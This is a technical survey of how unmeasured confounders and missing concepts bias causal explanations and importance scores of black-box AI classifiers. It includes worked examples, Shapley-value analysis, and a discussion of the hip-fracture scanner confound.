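# Unmeasured Confounders and Incomplete Domain Knowledge in Causal Explanations of AI Systems

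## What a causal explanation of an AI system is, and where confounders enter

A causal explanation of an AI system describes which factors affect the system's output and how the output would change if someone changed those factors. A rejected loan applicant may want such an explanation to find out what to do before applying again. A radiologist may want to know whether a computer's warning is based on the patient's lungs or on something irrelevant in the image. Most of these systems are black-box models. Anyone with access can see which output follows a given input (pixels, words or form fields), but the models' inner workings are secret or too complicated to understand.

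Two gaps in the evidence can make a causal explanation of an AI system wrong. The first is an unmeasured confounder, a factor missing from the data that affects two others and so makes them rise and fall together even if neither affects the other. The second is incomplete domain knowledge, meaning that nobody knows which variables matter or which of them cause which. Karimi (2026) argues in *Position* that researchers in explainable AI, the field that builds methods for explaining models, disagree so persistently because they have hardly looked for the causal model behind the systems they study, and he urges them to start. His proof that the true causal model would be enough to answer the field's main questions assumes there are no unmeasured confounders.

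### What would have been different

Much of this work takes its idea of explanation from the philosopher James Woodward, for whom explaining an outcome means answering a question about what would have been different. On his account, X helps to explain Y if, under suitable background conditions, some intervention on X changes the distribution of Y. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) starts from this account and gives the old example of the flagpole. The height of the pole explains the length of its shadow, not the reverse, although anyone who knows the sun's position can calculate either from the other. Correlation has no direction, so it cannot capture this difference, but intervention can, because making the pole taller lengthens the shadow, while lengthening the shadow by other means doesn't change the pole.

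An intervention can mislead if it is made in the wrong way. Low air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms, so the two are correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who sets the needle by hand. If she uses a random device to choose the setting, the correlation with storms disappears. If she instead sets the needle to match the air pressure, the correlation remains, and she may wrongly conclude that needles cause storms. The same entry describes a doctor who gives patients a useless drug, and they improve because being treated does them good. Here the doctor's action affected the outcome by a route that bypassed the drug. Woodward and others therefore require a "surgical" change in X, one that can affect Y only through X. An analyst who edits a tumour out of an X-ray but also blurs the surrounding tissue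 does not meet this requirement, because the blur could itself affect the AI system's output.

Some philosophers think an explanation requires more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* presents Woodward's account alongside a mechanistic one, on which an explanation must describe the parts of a system and how they work together to produce the outcome. A randomised trial can show that a drug cures people without showing how. For a neural network, a mechanistic explanation must describe the internal computations, which outsiders usually cannot inspect (and which bring missing variables of their own, discussed in a later section). Woodward's standard is less demanding, and people can apply it to a model they can only query.

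### A small causal model

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a classifier that flags chest X-rays for urgent attention, and an analyst wants to know whether fluid in the lung causes the classifier to flag an X-ray. Half of the patients are severely ill. Fluid is present in 80% of the severely ill and 20% of the others. Staff use a portable bedside machine to X-ray 90% of the severely ill and 10% of the others, and this machine leaves a small marker in the corner of the image. The classifier flags every image with the marker and no others.

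A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B. In this hospital, arrows run from severe illness to fluid, from severe illness to the portable machine, and from the portable machine to the flag. No arrow runs from fluid to the flag. A structural causal model adds to the graph the equation that produces each variable and the distribution of the outside influences. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, suggest thinking of it as a computer program that generates a population, with one line per variable of the form X := f(P, U). P stands for the direct causes of X, and U for random noise that is independent of the noise in every other line. The hospital's program has four lines:

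1. Severe := 1 with probability 0.5, otherwise 0
2. Fluid := 1 with probability 0.8 if Severe = 1, and with probability 0.2 if Severe = 0
3. Portable := 1 with probability 0.9 if Severe = 1, and with probability 0.1 if Severe = 0
4. Flag := Portable

Suppose the analyst looks only at records. Of the patients with fluid, 80% are severely ill, so the classifier flags 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of them, or P(Flag = 1 | Fluid = 1) = 0.74. By the same arithmetic, it flags 26% of the patients without fluid, or P(Flag = 1 | Fluid = 0) = 0.26. The difference of 48 percentage points looks like strong evidence that the classifier responds to fluid.

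An intervention gives a different result. The notation do(Fluid = 1) means that someone sets fluid to 1 from outside. This replaces line 2 of the program with "Fluid := 1" and removes the arrow from severe illness to fluid in the graph. The other lines stay the same. Half of the patients are still severely ill, the staff still choose machines as before, and the classifier flags 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of the pictures. It also flags 50% under do(Fluid = 0), so the true effect of fluid on the flag is zero. P(Flag = 1 | do(Fluid = 1)) therefore differs from P(Flag = 1 | Fluid = 1), and Hardt and Recht define confounding as this difference.

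The analyst can repair the error if the hospital has recorded the right thing. What misled her was a path from fluid back to severe illness and forward through the machine to the flag. A path that begins with an arrow into the supposed cause is a backdoor path, and backdoor adjustment means comparing only cases that are alike on some set of variables that blocks every such path. If Z stands for those variables, the formula is

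P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

With severity as Z, the classifier flags 90% of the severely ill and 10% of the others, whether or not they have fluid, and the weighted average is 50%. If nobody recorded severity but the files show which machine took each picture, comparing pictures from the same machine also works, because the path runs through the machine. An unmeasured common cause does not always ruin the analysis. Hardt and Recht make this point with a graph of the same shape.

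If the records contain neither severity nor the machine, the effect is not identified, meaning that the available data and the stated assumptions together do not determine a single value for it. Imagine a second hospital where no common cause links fluid and flag, and where the classifier does react to fluid, flagging 74% of pictures with it and 26% of pictures without. Both hospitals produce the same table of fluid and flags. Removing the fluid would change nothing in the first hospital, but in the second it would lower the flag rate for pictures with fluid from 74% to 26%. Another million X-rays would make the estimates of these percentages more precise, but would not help distinguish the two cases.

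Adjusting for every recorded variable can do harm, and knowing when it does requires domain knowledge about which way the causal arrows point. Hardt and Recht invent a population in which exercise prevents both overweight and heart disease. A third of its overweight people have heart disease, against a sixth of the whole population, yet making everyone overweight would leave the rate at a sixth, so adjusting for exercise is correct. They then reverse one arrow, so that being overweight leads some people to take up exercise and nobody else exercises. Now the rate is a sixth among overweight people and would also be a sixth if everyone were made overweight, and exercise is part of the route by which weight affects the heart. An analyst who still adjusts for exercise will remove a real effect from the estimate, even though the three variables are the same as before.

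### Three things someone may want explained

People who ask "Why did the model do that?" may want quite different things. Karimi sorts requests for explanation by whether they concern the data, the model or a particular decision. He notes that "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the causal structure of the world, whereas requests about internal architecture or feature weights are about the causal structure of the model. A slightly different division works better for locating confounders.

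Someone may want to understand the model's function, the rule that turns inputs into outputs. For example, they may ask what happens to the loan decision if the number in the income field goes up by 5,000. They may instead want to know how the output depends on concepts, which are properties people can name and might change, such as "fluid in the lung" or "steady employment", and which need not be inputs. Or they may want to understand the world that produced the data, such as what causes people to default on loans or break a hip. One loan application can raise all three kinds of question. Typing a higher income into the form is an intervention on the function's input, while finding a better-paid job is an intervention on the applicant that may also reset the field for years with the current employer, which the model may use as well.

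### The function has no hidden common causes

At the level of the function, confounding disappears, for a reason that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, set out with unusual care. They separate the true features of a person or object from the values that someone feeds into the algorithm. Normally the two coincide. But the output is computed from the fed-in values alone, and an experimenter can feed in whatever she likes. The true features may cause one another in any number of unknown ways, or the quantity being predicted may cause the features. None of this matters, because the only causal fact the argument needs is that the inputs cause the output. If she sets some inputs to x_T and leaves the others to vary as they naturally do, the expected output is

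E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

where the average runs over the usual joint distribution of the remaining inputs, untouched by the choice of x_T. Everything on the right-hand side is available to anyone who can query f and has a sample of typical inputs.

Testing a system on chosen inputs can separate influences that are mixed together in its logs. If three inputs share a hidden cause, they tend to vary together, so comparing logged cases by the value of one input mixes its influence with those of the other two. Janzing and colleagues show that adjusting for the other two inputs separates these influences even if the shared cause stays hidden. In one of their examples, f(x1, x2) = x1, and the two inputs are always equal in the data, each being 0 or 1 with equal probability. The logged output therefore always equals x2, as if x2 determined it. Feeding in x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 still gives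 an output of 1, because x2 has no effect on f.

These trials can include input combinations that never occur in practice, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 in the same example. This is harmless for a function this simple, but training data does little to shape a trained network's response to such combinations. An explanation built from these trials is correct about the function but may describe behaviour that no applicant or patient will ever meet.

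The argument also assumes that the experimenter controls the whole input, which she usually does not when she uses a commercial model through an interface. The company may add instructions that users never see, the system may carry over notes from earlier conversations, and a router may send different requests to different models. The output is then f(x, h), where x is what the user typed and h is everything else. Whether h is a confounder depends on what determines it. Hidden instructions that never change are a background condition, and her findings hold as long as those instructions stay the same. If a router picks a model by the length of the request, that choice is part of how the request affects the output, so it belongs to the effect she is measuring, although she may mistake it for a property of a single model.

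Memory can produce real confounding. Suppose a user once mentioned that she is a nurse, and the system stored the fact. She tends to phrase her requests in medical terms, and the system, with the stored note in its input, tends to give technical answers. Anyone who studies the logs will find that medical phrasing goes with technical answers, and may credit the phrasing with an effect that is partly due to the note. Time can also be a confounder. If an auditor sends one version of a question on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and the company rewrites its hidden instructions overnight, the date affects both the wording and the answer. Using fresh sessions and a random order of trials removes both problems because, as in a randomised medical trial, only chance decides which version is sent. The result is still an average over the hidden settings in force during the test, and it may not hold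 once those settings change.

### Concepts, and the list that leaves one out

Few people want an explanation in terms of individual pixels. Changing one background pixel of a photograph has no effect on the predicted label, but changing the whole background or the lighting may change the label completely. Sani and colleagues therefore want explanations in terms of what they call macro-level features, such as fluid in the lung or the shape of a wing. Moving from pixels to these features reintroduces confounding.

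Their model of the situation has four layers. A true condition, such as a disease, influences a set of concepts. The concepts may influence one another, and together they determine the pixels. The pixels alone determine the classifier's output. Only some of the concepts are recorded, typically those that an expert thought of or an annotator had time for. An unrecorded concept that matters to the classifier can be a common cause of a recorded concept and the output, or it can carry the influence of such a cause, as the portable machine did in the invented hospital. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser call the result induced unmeasured confounding. It arises from the analyst's choice of which concepts to record, since the classifier is the same whether the explanation uses pixels or concepts.

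One of their simulations demonstrates the mechanism. They generated black-and-white images containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles, and built a classifier whose output depends only on the two kinds of bar. Horizontal bars make triangles more likely. Under their equations, a triangle appears in about 62% of images with a horizontal bar and about 17% of those without. They then left the horizontal bar off the list of concepts, as a careless or uninformed annotator might. Triangles were still associated with the classifier's output, and no other concept on the list explained the association. An analyst who ranked concepts by association would therefore report that the classifier responds to triangles, even though adding or erasing one would not change its output. This error is certain because, unlike with real images, they knew every concept and every causal link.

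Avoiding this problem by experimenting is harder here than with the function, because the analyst cannot set "fluid in the lung" directly. She needs a picture that differs from the original in the fluid and in nothing else that the classifier uses, and to judge whether she has one, she must know what else the classifier uses. Later sections cover attempts to produce such pairs of inputs, methods that search the data for signs of a hidden common cause, and how omitting a concept affects the importance scores that many explanation tools report.

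The same difficulty affects attributes of people. Suppose a lender's model uses only income and payment history. Family wealth, which no form records, affects both where people live and what they earn. An auditor who compares decisions by neighbourhood will therefore find that applicants from some areas fare much better. That may be useful to know, particularly if she is concerned with who gets loans. But an applicant who moved to one of those areas would get the same decision as before, because the model does not use neighbourhood.

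### The world behind the data

The world itself is the hardest of the three to explain, because nobody can rerun it. Hardt and Recht discuss a real counterpart to Karimi's question about male applicants, the 1973 graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of 8,442 men and 35% of 4,321 women. Yet four of the six largest departments admitted women at a higher rate than men, and the original study concluded that women had applied to more crowded fields. Hardt and Recht do not think this settles whether there was discrimination, because the records contain no measure of how qualified the applicants were. If the women who applied to engineering were better qualified than the men, equal admission rates would be a sign of unfairness. A model trained to predict admission from these records could reproduce the percentages perfectly, but probing it would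 not reveal how qualified the applicants were.

Many explanation methods switch one feature from 0 to 1, hold the others fixed, and record how much the prediction changes. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) call this change the model intervention effect. A non-zero average effect does not generally mean that the feature directly causes the outcome in reality, and they examine when it does. They cite the link between ice cream sales and drownings: a model trained on both will predict more drownings when someone raises the sales figure, even though ice cream sales do not cause drownings.

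They prove that the reading is correct under four conditions. The model must reproduce the conditional probabilities in the data exactly. The data must satisfy statistical faithfulness, which means that every independence in them reflects the causal graph and not a coincidental cancellation. No feature may be a consequence of the outcome, and there must be no unobserved variables. The result is attractive because it requires little domain knowledge. An expert has to know only that each feature comes before the outcome. That is m facts for m features, whereas a complete causal graph would require about m²/2. For example, biologists know that gene activity produces proteins long before they know how the genes affect one another.

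The fourth condition is the one that fails in practice, and Cheng and colleagues work out the consequences. They hold that no causal reading is possible if the outcome has a hidden direct cause with no cause or effect among the recorded features. If the hidden cause does have a recorded cause or effect, the method still finds the direct causes but can add false ones. In the drowning example, suppose hot weather is unrecorded, and ice cream sales depend on the heat and on whether the shops offer a discount. Discounts have nothing to do with drowning. But among days with equal sales, those without a discount were probably hotter, so a good model will use the discount to estimate the heat, and the discount will show a non-zero effect. An independence test exposes this false cause, because discounts and drownings are unrelated when sales are not held fixed. The test misses false causes that are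 connected to the outcome by certain chains of hidden common causes. Cheng and colleagues report that these were rare in their experiments, which used partly synthetic data.

Their standard of success is generous, though, because they count a feature as correctly found if it is an effect of a hidden direct cause and so can stand in for that cause. For example, if hot weather is a hidden direct cause of drownings relative to the variables under study, ice cream sales count as a correct finding because hot weather increases them. That may be good enough for judging whether a model has picked up on something related to the outcome, but not for a reader who wants to act on the results. On Woodward's account, the finding is still a mistake, because changing ice cream sales would not change the number of drownings.

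### A classifier that found the scanner

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) gives a real example of a confounder in training data. The study used 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. The image model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with a fracture above a randomly chosen one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same kind of model could identify which scanner had taken the X-ray, with an AUC of 1.00, and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, with an AUC of 0.79.

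The scanner used can be associated with hip fracture without causing it, because a patient who has fallen and one with a long-standing ache may go to different departments, with different machines and different degrees of urgency. The machines also leave traces in the pixels. Data on how the hospital handled the case, without the images, predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, better than the images did, and adding the images brought no improvement.

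To find out what the image model was using, Badgeley and colleagues kept the 207 fracture images in their test set and changed the non-fracture images they compared them with. The AUC was 0.77 against randomly chosen non-fracture images and 0.76 against images from patients of similar age and sex. It fell to 0.67 when they matched on all the patient variables, including weight, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58) when they also matched on scanner, department, priority and the other hospital variables. The model's scores for the fracture images were the same in every comparison, but they no longer separated broken hips from intact ones once the comparison patients were matched on both patient and hospital variables.

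A weak model may explain part of this. Badgeley and colleagues started from a network pretrained on everyday photographs, shrank the X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels, and let the final classifier use only ten summary numbers per picture. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten. With so little other information, the classifier could hardly avoid using the scanner, so the result is poor evidence about what a well-built classifier would do.

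This example shows how the three kinds of explanation can differ. An explanation of the function would correctly include the effect that pixels with traces of the scanner have on the output, and that effect is not confounded. An explanation in terms of concepts that included "fracture" but omitted "scanner" would wrongly attribute the output to fracture detection. Someone who treated the model as a guide to the world might wrongly conclude that some scanners harm hips.

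The error also affects the doctor who uses the score. If she believes that it reflects only the bone, she will add what she knows about the patient's age and recent falls, and count some of the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient variables as though the two were independent. The combination reached an AUC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss was small and came from a simulation, but the doctor would have no way to notice it.

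They then ran the same kind of test on a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had developed in Australia, and its AUC stayed at 0.99 under the fullest matching available. That model had about twice as many training images, a fracture rate of 12%, and a preliminary step that cropped each image to the hip joint at higher resolution, which would also have removed markings at the edges. So reliance on the scanner is not inevitable. However, the Australian records had fewer variables to match on, and matching can only rule out recorded confounders.

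## How a missing concept distorts importance scores

Leaving a concept off the list changes the scores of the remaining concepts. In a simple enough model, an analyst can calculate the change exactly.

### The size of the error

Suppose a classifier's output is 2A + 3B, where A and B are concepts that are either present (1) or absent (0) in an image. A could be fluid in the lung, and B the portable machine's marker from the previous section. Adding A alone raises the output by 2, which is A's true effect. Nobody has recorded B, which appears in 80% of the images with A and 20% of those without. The two tend to occur together because of a common cause, such as severe illness, and not because A produces B.

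The analyst compares the average output for the two groups of images:

- with A, 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4
- without A, 0 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.6

The difference is 3.8, nearly twice the true effect. The extra 1.8 is B's effect of 3 multiplied by 0.6, the amount by which B is more common among images with A. For any output of the form aA + bB,

apparent effect of A = a + b × [P(B = 1 | A = 1) − P(B = 1 | A = 0)]

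Statisticians call the last term omitted-variable bias. For concepts measured on a scale, the slope Cov(A, B)/Var(A) replaces the bracket. If the analyst adjusts for other recorded concepts in a linear regression, the bracket becomes A's coefficient in a regression of B on A and those other concepts.

So the omission causes no error if the model ignores B, or if B is equally common with and without A. Otherwise the error can go in either direction. With b = −3 the apparent effect of A is 0.2, and A looks almost irrelevant. With b = −5 the apparent effect is −1, and the analyst concludes that adding A lowers the output. With a = 0 and b = 3, she gives a score of 1.8 to a concept that the model doesn't use, as happened with the triangles in the simulation by Sani and colleagues.

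As with exercise and weight in the previous section, the direction of causation matters. If A caused B and nothing else linked them, 3.8 would be the correct total effect of A.

Adjusting for an inaccurate record of B removes only part of the error. Suppose an annotator mislabels whether B is present in one image out of ten, regardless of A. Comparing images with the same annotation for B then gives an effect of 2.84, which leaves almost half of the bias in place.

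### Shapley values, and what to put in place of an absent feature

Many explanation tools report Shapley values instead of simple differences. The idea comes from game theory, where it is a way of dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the payout is the gap between the model's output for one case and its average output. The features join one at a time. Each receives the change in expected output when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. For feature i out of n,

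φ_i = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

where T runs over all sets of features that leave out i, v(T) is the expected output when only the features in T are known, and the weight is the share of orders in which exactly the features in T come before i. The credits always add up to the payout.

A trained model cannot run with some of its inputs missing, so anyone who calculates v(T) has to fill in the absent features. They can condition, averaging over the values those features take in cases that match the known ones, or intervene, averaging over the values they take in all cases. When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, in 2017, they proposed conditioning as the ideal and used intervention as a convenient approximation that assumes the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that intervention gives the right quantity,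 and they wrote partly to stop others from trying to improve the software by making it condition more accurately.

Their argument uses the model f(x1, x2) = x1 from the previous section, whose two inputs are always equal. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so the importance scores divide the difference of ½ between the inputs. Under conditioning, learning that x2 = 1 reveals that x1 = 1, which raises the expected output from ½ to 1. So x2 gets ½ if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, which averages to ¼. This is the same score x1 gets, although the model never uses x2. Under intervention, x2 gets 0 and x1 gets the full ½.

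Shapley's scheme guarantees that a player who contributes nothing to the game v receives nothing. In the conditioning game, x2 does contribute, because knowing it helps to predict the output, so it receives credit even though the model ignores it. Only intervention guarantees zero credit to every feature the model ignores, a property that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) presents as standard.

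Some researchers, however, argue that intervening on highly correlated features gives wrong explanations because it averages over combinations that rarely occur. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reviews this dispute and proposes a third approach, intervening on a feature and then letting the features it affects change as they would in the world. A feature then gets credit for its total effect, which the method divides into a direct part and a part that runs through other features. This approach requires the analyst to supply causal knowledge about how the features affect one another.

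The choice matters even in the small model. Suppose half of all images contain A. For an image with both A and B, the output is 5 and the average is 2.5, which leaves a difference of 2.5 to divide among the concepts.

| Calculation | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention, when A and B share a cause | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Conditioning | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| Intervention, when A causes B | 1.45 | 1.05 |
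| B missing from the list, output estimated from logs | 1.90 | none |

The conditioning figures depend only on how often the concepts occur together, so they are the same whichever way the arrows run. In the last row A is the only player, so there are no absent features and the dispute over how to fill them in doesn't apply. A gets 4.4 − 2.5 = 1.9, when its proper share is 1. Janzing and colleagues can recommend intervention because they are explaining inputs, which the analyst can set as she likes. In this example she can't produce an image with A and a typical amount of B. She has only her logs, which B has already affected.

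A variable's score can also fall sharply when the list of variables gets longer. Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, trained random forests and neural networks on data with nine variables and a known causal structure. The importance measures rated some variables as unimportant even though they were strongly correlated with the outcome. This happens because once a regression model has the variable through which a cause acts, the cause adds nothing to the prediction. In the invented hospital, where severe illness affects the flag only through the portable machine, severity gets a score of zero if the list also includes the machine, and all the importance if someone removes it. Vowels had previously used importance scores to study the real world, and now advises against it. Both scores for severity are reasonable to someone who knows what was on the list, but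 a reader who sees only a bar chart usually doesn't know.

### A score of zero for a concept that matters

So far the missing concept has added its effect to A's. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser give an example in which the missing concept and the recorded one interact, and here the damage is harder to see. There are three concepts. The true condition influences all of them, and Z2 and Z3 also influence Z1. The classifier's output is

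μ0·Z1·Z3 + μ1·Z1 + μ2·Z2

They calculate the Shapley value of Z1 by intervention, as Janzing and colleagues recommend, but with concepts as the players. For a case with values z1 and z3 the correct answer is

½ μ0 { z1·E[Z3] − E[Z1·Z3] + z1·z3 − z3·E[Z1] } + μ1 { z1 − E[Z1] }

If Z3 is missing from the list, the same procedure gives

(z1 − E[Z1]) × (μ0·z3 + μ1)

When Z1 is exactly average, the second formula gives 0, so the analyst reports that Z1 made no difference. The correct value is −½ μ0 · Cov(Z1, Z3), which is zero only if Z1 and Z3 do not vary together or do not interact.

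The half arises because Z1 joins before Z3 in only half of the orders. When Z1 joins after Z3, replacing its average with its actual value changes nothing, because the two are equal. When Z1 joins first, high values of Z1 and Z3 tend to occur together until it joins, so the average product is larger than the product of the averages. Fixing Z1 breaks this link, and the expected output falls by μ0 times the covariance.

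As an invented example, suppose μ0 is 4 and Z1 and Z3 are always equal, taking the values 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. The average of 4·Z1·Z3 is then 6. Fixing Z1 at its average of 1 lowers this average by 2, to 4. Z1 gets credit for this drop in half of the orders, so its credit should be −1, but the analyst reports 0.

Their calculation leaves Z3 at whatever value it has in the image. That describes an analyst who can alter Z1 in a picture while everything she failed to record stays put. For her, subtracting one formula from the other gives an error of

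½ μ0 × [ (z1 − E[Z1]) (z3 − E[Z3]) + Cov(Z1, Z3) ]

which averages μ0 · Cov(Z1, Z3) over all cases and vanishes if μ0 = 0. So she would be right about A in the model 2A + 3B, where the concepts do not interact. An analyst who works only from logs makes a different mistake. In the example with numbers, her logs show an output of 4 whenever Z1 is 1, against an average of 6, and she gives Z1 a credit of −2. The same missing concept yields 0 or −2 depending on how she works, and the right answer is −1.

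One could defend the 0 as an answer to the narrower question of whether this image's Z1 matters given its Z3. But the analyst doesn't know Z3 exists, so she can't tell anyone that this is the question she answered.

### If the graph already shows the hidden cause

There has since been some progress on Shapley values with hidden confounders, for analysts who know the causal graph. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, study the version in which v(T) is the expected outcome after intervening on the features in T, or E[Y | do(T = x_T)]. Hidden common causes may prevent the data from identifying some of these quantities. With d features there are 2^d sets, and under earlier methods an analyst could be well into the calculation before finding one whose value was not identified, which would invalidate the whole result. Witter and colleagues prove that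 if the d interventions on single features are all identified, then v(T) is identified for every set T. For 20 features, that means 20 checks instead of up to about a million.

They also reduce the computation. If every causal path from X1 to the outcome passes through X3, setting both has the same effect on the outcome as setting X3 alone, so {X1, X3} and {X3} can share one value. The number of distinct values is between d and 2^d, and in the graphs they learned from real datasets it was usually well below 2^d.

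In the model 2A + 3B, the graph would have an arrow from A to the output and a hidden common cause linking them. The effect of A is then not identified, so the check would keep the analyst from confidently reporting the wrong value of 1.9. But if she leaves the hidden cause off the graph, A passes the check and she gets 1.9 anyway. Sani and colleagues had made the same objection to an earlier proposal of this kind, since nobody knows the correct graph in their setting.

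*ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) instead uses Shapley values to divide confounding among the recorded variables, showing which contribute most to the bias that adjustment removes. This could help a medical team decide which variables it must keep measuring. The method covers only observed confounding, so it cannot assign a share to a variable that nobody recorded.

### Six estimators with the same blind spot

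One possible way around the problem is to borrow better statistical methods from medicine and economics, as Khademi and Honavar (2020) did in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*. They treat each feature in turn as a medical treatment and the model's output as the patient's outcome. They then reweight the logged cases so that the other features no longer vary with the treatment, and estimate the treatment's average effect. They did this with six weighting methods.

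Khademi and Honavar first tested the methods on a network trained on artificial data in which only three of twelve features determine the label. All six methods found those three. They report that the methods found no others, but four of the six also picked out the twelfth feature, whose p-value of 0.04 falls below their 5% threshold. One or two false positives are normal with so many tests.

The results on real data were less consistent. For a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from age, gender and 16 voice measurements, the methods agreed that age raises the predicted score by about 15 to 17 points. For one measure of jitter, however, one method estimated an effect of −2,714 and another +23,826, both with p-values below 0.01. This is probably because several of the voice measures are nearly identical, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Khademi and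 Honavar acknowledge that the methods sometimes disagree even on the sign of an effect, and advise trusting the results on which the methods agree.

That advice helps with unstable estimates, but agreement among the six methods is no evidence against a hidden confounder, because they all assume there isn't one. If B were missing from the logs of the model 2A + 3B, all six methods would agree almost perfectly on 3.8, given enough data. Khademi and Honavar write that the assumption is "untestable from observational data alone", and that a causal model that could justify it would itself rest on prior knowledge that the same data can't confirm.

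This admission matters little when the features are the model's complete inputs, because nothing outside the inputs affects the output. It matters more in their experiment with handwritten digits, where they compressed each image from 784 pixels to ten summary variables and estimated the effect of those ten. They present this as a strength, since the method works for any variables derived from the inputs. But the classifier took the pixels as input, so information lost in compression could still affect its output and vary with the ten variables. This is the induced confounding that Sani and colleagues describe.

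### Standing in for the concept nobody recorded

Gao and Chen (2024) try to correct for the missing concept directly in *MCCE* (Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer). They assume that a weighted sum of all the relevant concepts, recorded or not, would reproduce the model's output exactly, so an explanation is correct if it gets the weights right. They show that the unrecorded concepts leave a remainder in the equation and argue that it prevents unbiased weights, but they don't work out how large the bias is. The formula for omitted concepts gives its size. It also adds a condition they leave unstated, that the missing concept must vary with the recorded ones for the weights to be biased.

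They remedy this by building substitutes, which they call pseudo-concepts. They take the vector of numbers a language model uses internally to represent a text and remove everything that the recorded concepts can predict by linear regression. What remains forms the pseudo-concepts. They then fit the model's output to the recorded concepts and pseudo-concepts together.

Gao and Chen tested this on CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews in which people have rewritten texts to change one concept at a time (the next section describes it and its error measure). The concepts are food, service, ambiance and noise, and one or two of them were withheld from each explanation method. One competing method, labelled "other review" here, uses the output for a different review that has the desired concepts. The S-Learner is a regression on the recorded concepts alone. The Causal Proxy Model is a second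 language model trained on pairs of original and rewritten reviews. These are the errors in explaining a classifier built on the language model BERT, where lower is better. The L2 error measures mistakes in both size and direction, and the cosine error measures only mistakes in direction.

| Method | L2, one hidden | L2, two hidden | Cosine, one hidden | Cosine, two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
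| Other review | 1.52 | 1.52 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| S-Learner | 1.10 | 1.29 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Causal Proxy Model | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| MCCE | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

MCCE clearly beats the plain regression and is about level with the Causal Proxy Model, which is impressive because it needs no rewritten reviews for training. The results for RoBERTa and Llama 3, two other language models, look similar. (One row for Llama 3 may contain a copying error, since three of its four figures repeat RoBERTa's.)

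Gao and Chen take the gain over the S-Learner as evidence that pseudo-concepts reduce the bias from missing concepts. The algebra suggests another explanation. By construction the pseudo-concepts are uncorrelated with the recorded concepts, and adding an uncorrelated variable to a least-squares regression leaves the other weights where they were. In the model 2A + 3B, let the internal vector contain B perfectly. The part of B that A can predict is 0.2 + 0.6A, and the leftover R is B minus that. Rewriting the output in terms of A and R gives

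2A + 3B = 0.6 + 3.8A + 3R

The fit is now perfect, and the weight on A is still 3.8.

Errors can still fall because of how both methods calculate an effect. They predict the output after the change and subtract the classifier's actual output before it, so any error in the prediction for that text carries over into the estimated effect. For example, suppose an image with A and B has an output of 5, and removing A would lower it to 3, a change of −2. A regression on A alone predicts 0.6 for any image without A and so gives a change of −4.4. With the pseudo-concept, the prediction is 1.2 and the estimated change is −3.8. Averaged over all images, the error falls from 2.04 to 1.8, but the weight is still biased by 1.8. MCCE may therefore be useful for predicting how the classifier's output for a given text will change. There is less reason to trust the weights that Gao and Chen offer as a general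 account of the classifier, since a linear regression would produce the same ones.

The method requires assuming that the missing concept has a linear effect on the output and that the internal vector contains all the information about it. An analyst can partly check the first assumption by seeing how well the sum fits. She could check the second for a concept she had hidden on purpose, but not for one that nobody has thought of. Even if both assumptions hold, the part of the vector that varies with A could reflect A or B, and the method assigns all of it to A. Gao and Chen note that they had only one dataset to test on, with four concepts.

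### Using the label to clean up the concepts

*Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) examines a hidden factor that distorts how people record concepts. The paper covers concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of concepts from an image and then predict the label from those concepts, so the concepts serve as the explanation. In the bird photographs that Sani and colleagues also used, annotators recorded 312 concepts for 11,788 pictures of 200 species. For 112 of the concepts, a network could predict the annotation better from the photograph than from the species. The concepts with the largest gaps all concerned colour, such as a green back or an orange tail. Bahadori and Heckerman suspect that light and surroundings influence both the photograph and the annotation. For example, one annotator was certain that a pelagic cormorant in a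 greenish picture had a green back.

They use instrumental variables. An instrument influences the supposed cause but is unrelated to the hidden confounder, so the variation it produces in the cause is not confounded. Their instrument is the label, which here is the species. They replace each annotation with the average for that species, train a network to predict these averages from photographs, and then predict the species from the network's concepts. For the cormorant, the species average for a green back was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The corrected network gave 0.11, where the annotator had given 1.

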